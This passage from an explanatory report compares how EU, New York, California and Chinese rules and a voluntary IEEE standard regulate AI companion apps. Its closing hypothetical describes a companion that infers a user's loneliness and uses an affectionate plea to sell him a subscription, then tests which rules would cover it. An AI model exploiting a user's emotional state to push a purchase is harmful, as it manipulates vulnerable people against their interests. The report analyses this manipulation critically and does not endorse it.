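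The ban can apply even if a company never meant its system to distort anyone's behaviour. A second ban covers systems that cause such harm by exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both have applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have to assess each case on its facts, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, according to BABL AI's *EU Releases Draft Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under AI Act*.

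The Act also bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, which are measurements of a person's body or behaviour. The law firm CMS gives recruitment as an example. An employer may not analyse a candidate's voice for nervousness in an interview, but the ban would not stop it from looking for nervousness in her written application. Similarly, a school may not use a virtual tutor that detects disappointment in pupils' faces. According to the law firm Freshfields, typing patterns also count as biometric data, while tiredness and pain do not count as emotions.

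Elsewhere, emotion recognition from biometric data is legal, but the Act classes it as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the main duties for such systems until 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will mostly be exempt from these duties unless their design changes significantly. The amendment kept the existing bans and added one on systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The new ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, is relevant to companions that users model on real people.

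The disclosure duties took effect as scheduled on 2 August 2026. A company that uses biometric emotion recognition must tell the people exposed to it, though this duty doesn't require the company to explain why it uses the system. Developers of conversational systems must make sure users know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say that one clear notice before the first conversation is usually enough. Companions are likely to need periodic reminders too, because users may become attached to them. A notice hidden in the terms of service isn't sufficient, and a companion must say that it is AI when a user asks. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

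Two agents that behave identically may face different regulators under the Act, depending on who made the underlying model. If the same company makes both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the Commission's AI Office enforces the Act. It can demand information, inspect offices, order access to the system and impose fines. A small companion app that runs on another company's model will usually answer to a national authority instead.

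### New York and California

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. It covers systems that simulate a lasting human relationship by remembering past conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Companies that operate these systems must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. They must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

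California's Senate Bill 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. A company must disclose that its companion chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and must publish its procedure for handling suicidal users. When the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also suggest a break every three hours and take steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, companies must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but these reports will not show how many people in danger they missed.

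Neither law, as enacted, requires a companion to let users leave without pressing them to stay, or restricts how a company uses an estimate of a user's loneliness. Reminders that a companion is an AI also do little about attachment in users who already know that.

### China

China's rules come closest to covering the whole process. Five government agencies issued them in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026). They apply to services that imitate a human personality and provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, study aids and work assistants are exempt if they don't provide such interaction.

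The law firm City-Yuwa has published a full Japanese translation of the rules, City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Several articles match the safeguards described above:

| Safeguard | What the Chinese rules require |
|---|---|
| Purpose of the service | Companies may not aim to replace social contact, control users psychologically or make them dependent |
| Replies | Companies may not cater to users so excessively that it induces dependence and damages their real relationships |
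| Goodbyes | The service must stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and may not keep talking to prevent it |
| Memory | Users can copy and delete their chat history |
| Crises | The company must intervene when a user's life is clearly in danger, and contact a guardian or emergency contact |

In China, companies may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors. They must also remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) says companies must remind only users who show signs of dependence, but the legal provision sets no such limit.

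The right to delete chat history doesn't clearly cover the conclusions an agent has drawn from it. The duty to contact somebody could cause false alarms, although limiting it to cases of clear danger should reduce them. A user who knows that the app may call his mother might also stop mentioning suicide.

A company must assess the safety of its service before launch, and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when a violation has harmed someone's life or health. But the authorities can also order a service to close, and app stores must refuse or remove apps that break the rules. A large company would probably fear these measures more than the fines. The law firm Latham & Watkins thinks the rules are unlikely to apply to companies operating from abroad.

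### A voluntary standard

The engineering association IEEE published a standard on emulated empathy, IEEE 7014, in 2024. It sets out ethical considerations and practices for designing and using systems that identify, respond to or simulate emotional states. Unlike the EU's rules on emotion recognition, it isn't limited to biometric data, so it can cover an agent that infers emotions from text. The standard is voluntary, and there seems to be no published evidence that users are better off when products follow it.

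### A subscription sold to a lonely user

Suppose a man tells a companion app most evenings that he has nobody to eat with. The app infers from his messages that he is lonely. It then tells him how much it would miss their dinners and offers him unlimited conversations for €15 a month, and he subscribes.

| Rule | Does it cover the sale? |
|---|---|
| EU ban on manipulation | Only if the harm is significant |
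| EU ban on exploiting vulnerable people | Probably not, if loneliness is his only vulnerability |
| EU rules on emotion recognition | No, because the app used only text |
| EU disclosure duty | It must say that it is an AI, but not that it inferred his loneliness |
| EU consumer law | Possibly, as an unfair sales practice |
| EU data protection law | Yes, for the use of his personal data |
| New York and California companion laws | No, though they require other safeguards |
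| Chinese rules | Yes, if manipulation led him to an unreasonable decision that harmed his interests |

The EU's ban on manipulation is the hardest to apply. The plea may well be a manipulative technique, but €15 a month is probably not significant harm for most people. The case would be stronger if the companion kept selling him extras until he had spent his savings, because ThePrint reports that the banned practices include manipulative designs that push people into "substantial financial commitments". If he cancelled dinners with his brother to talk to the companion, the damage to his health and relationships might count too, but he would have to show that the app caused that damage.

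The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices can apply without significant harm. It restricts traders from knowingly exploiting a misfortune serious enough to impair a customer's judgement. Ordinary loneliness may not be serious enough, but a company that has labelled a customer "lonely" would find it hard to deny that it knew. The European Commission also notes that a companion app may have to tell customers before they subscribe that its service relies on AI, even if this is obvious, but that wouldn't tell them why they received a particular offer.

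Data protection law gives users the right to ask what personal data a company holds about them and to stop it from using the data for direct marketing. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the developer of the companion app Replika, €5 million, partly because Luka had no valid legal basis for processing users' data.

Other rules would apply if the case were slightly different. If the app had detected his loneliness from his voice, it would have had to tell him it was using emotion recognition. If he were 80 and confused about what he was buying, the ban on exploiting age or disability might apply, but only if the harm was significant. If his employer had provided the companion and it analysed his voice for signs of loneliness, the workplace ban would probably apply, even if it never tried to sell him anything.

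In the original case, the man sees only an affectionate message and an offer, so he has little reason to complain. Any evidence that his loneliness prompted the offer is in the company's records, but there may be none, because a language model might have made the connection without writing it down. To prove the connection, an investigator might have to run the same sales conversation with many simulated users, some lonely and some not, and compare the offers they receive.
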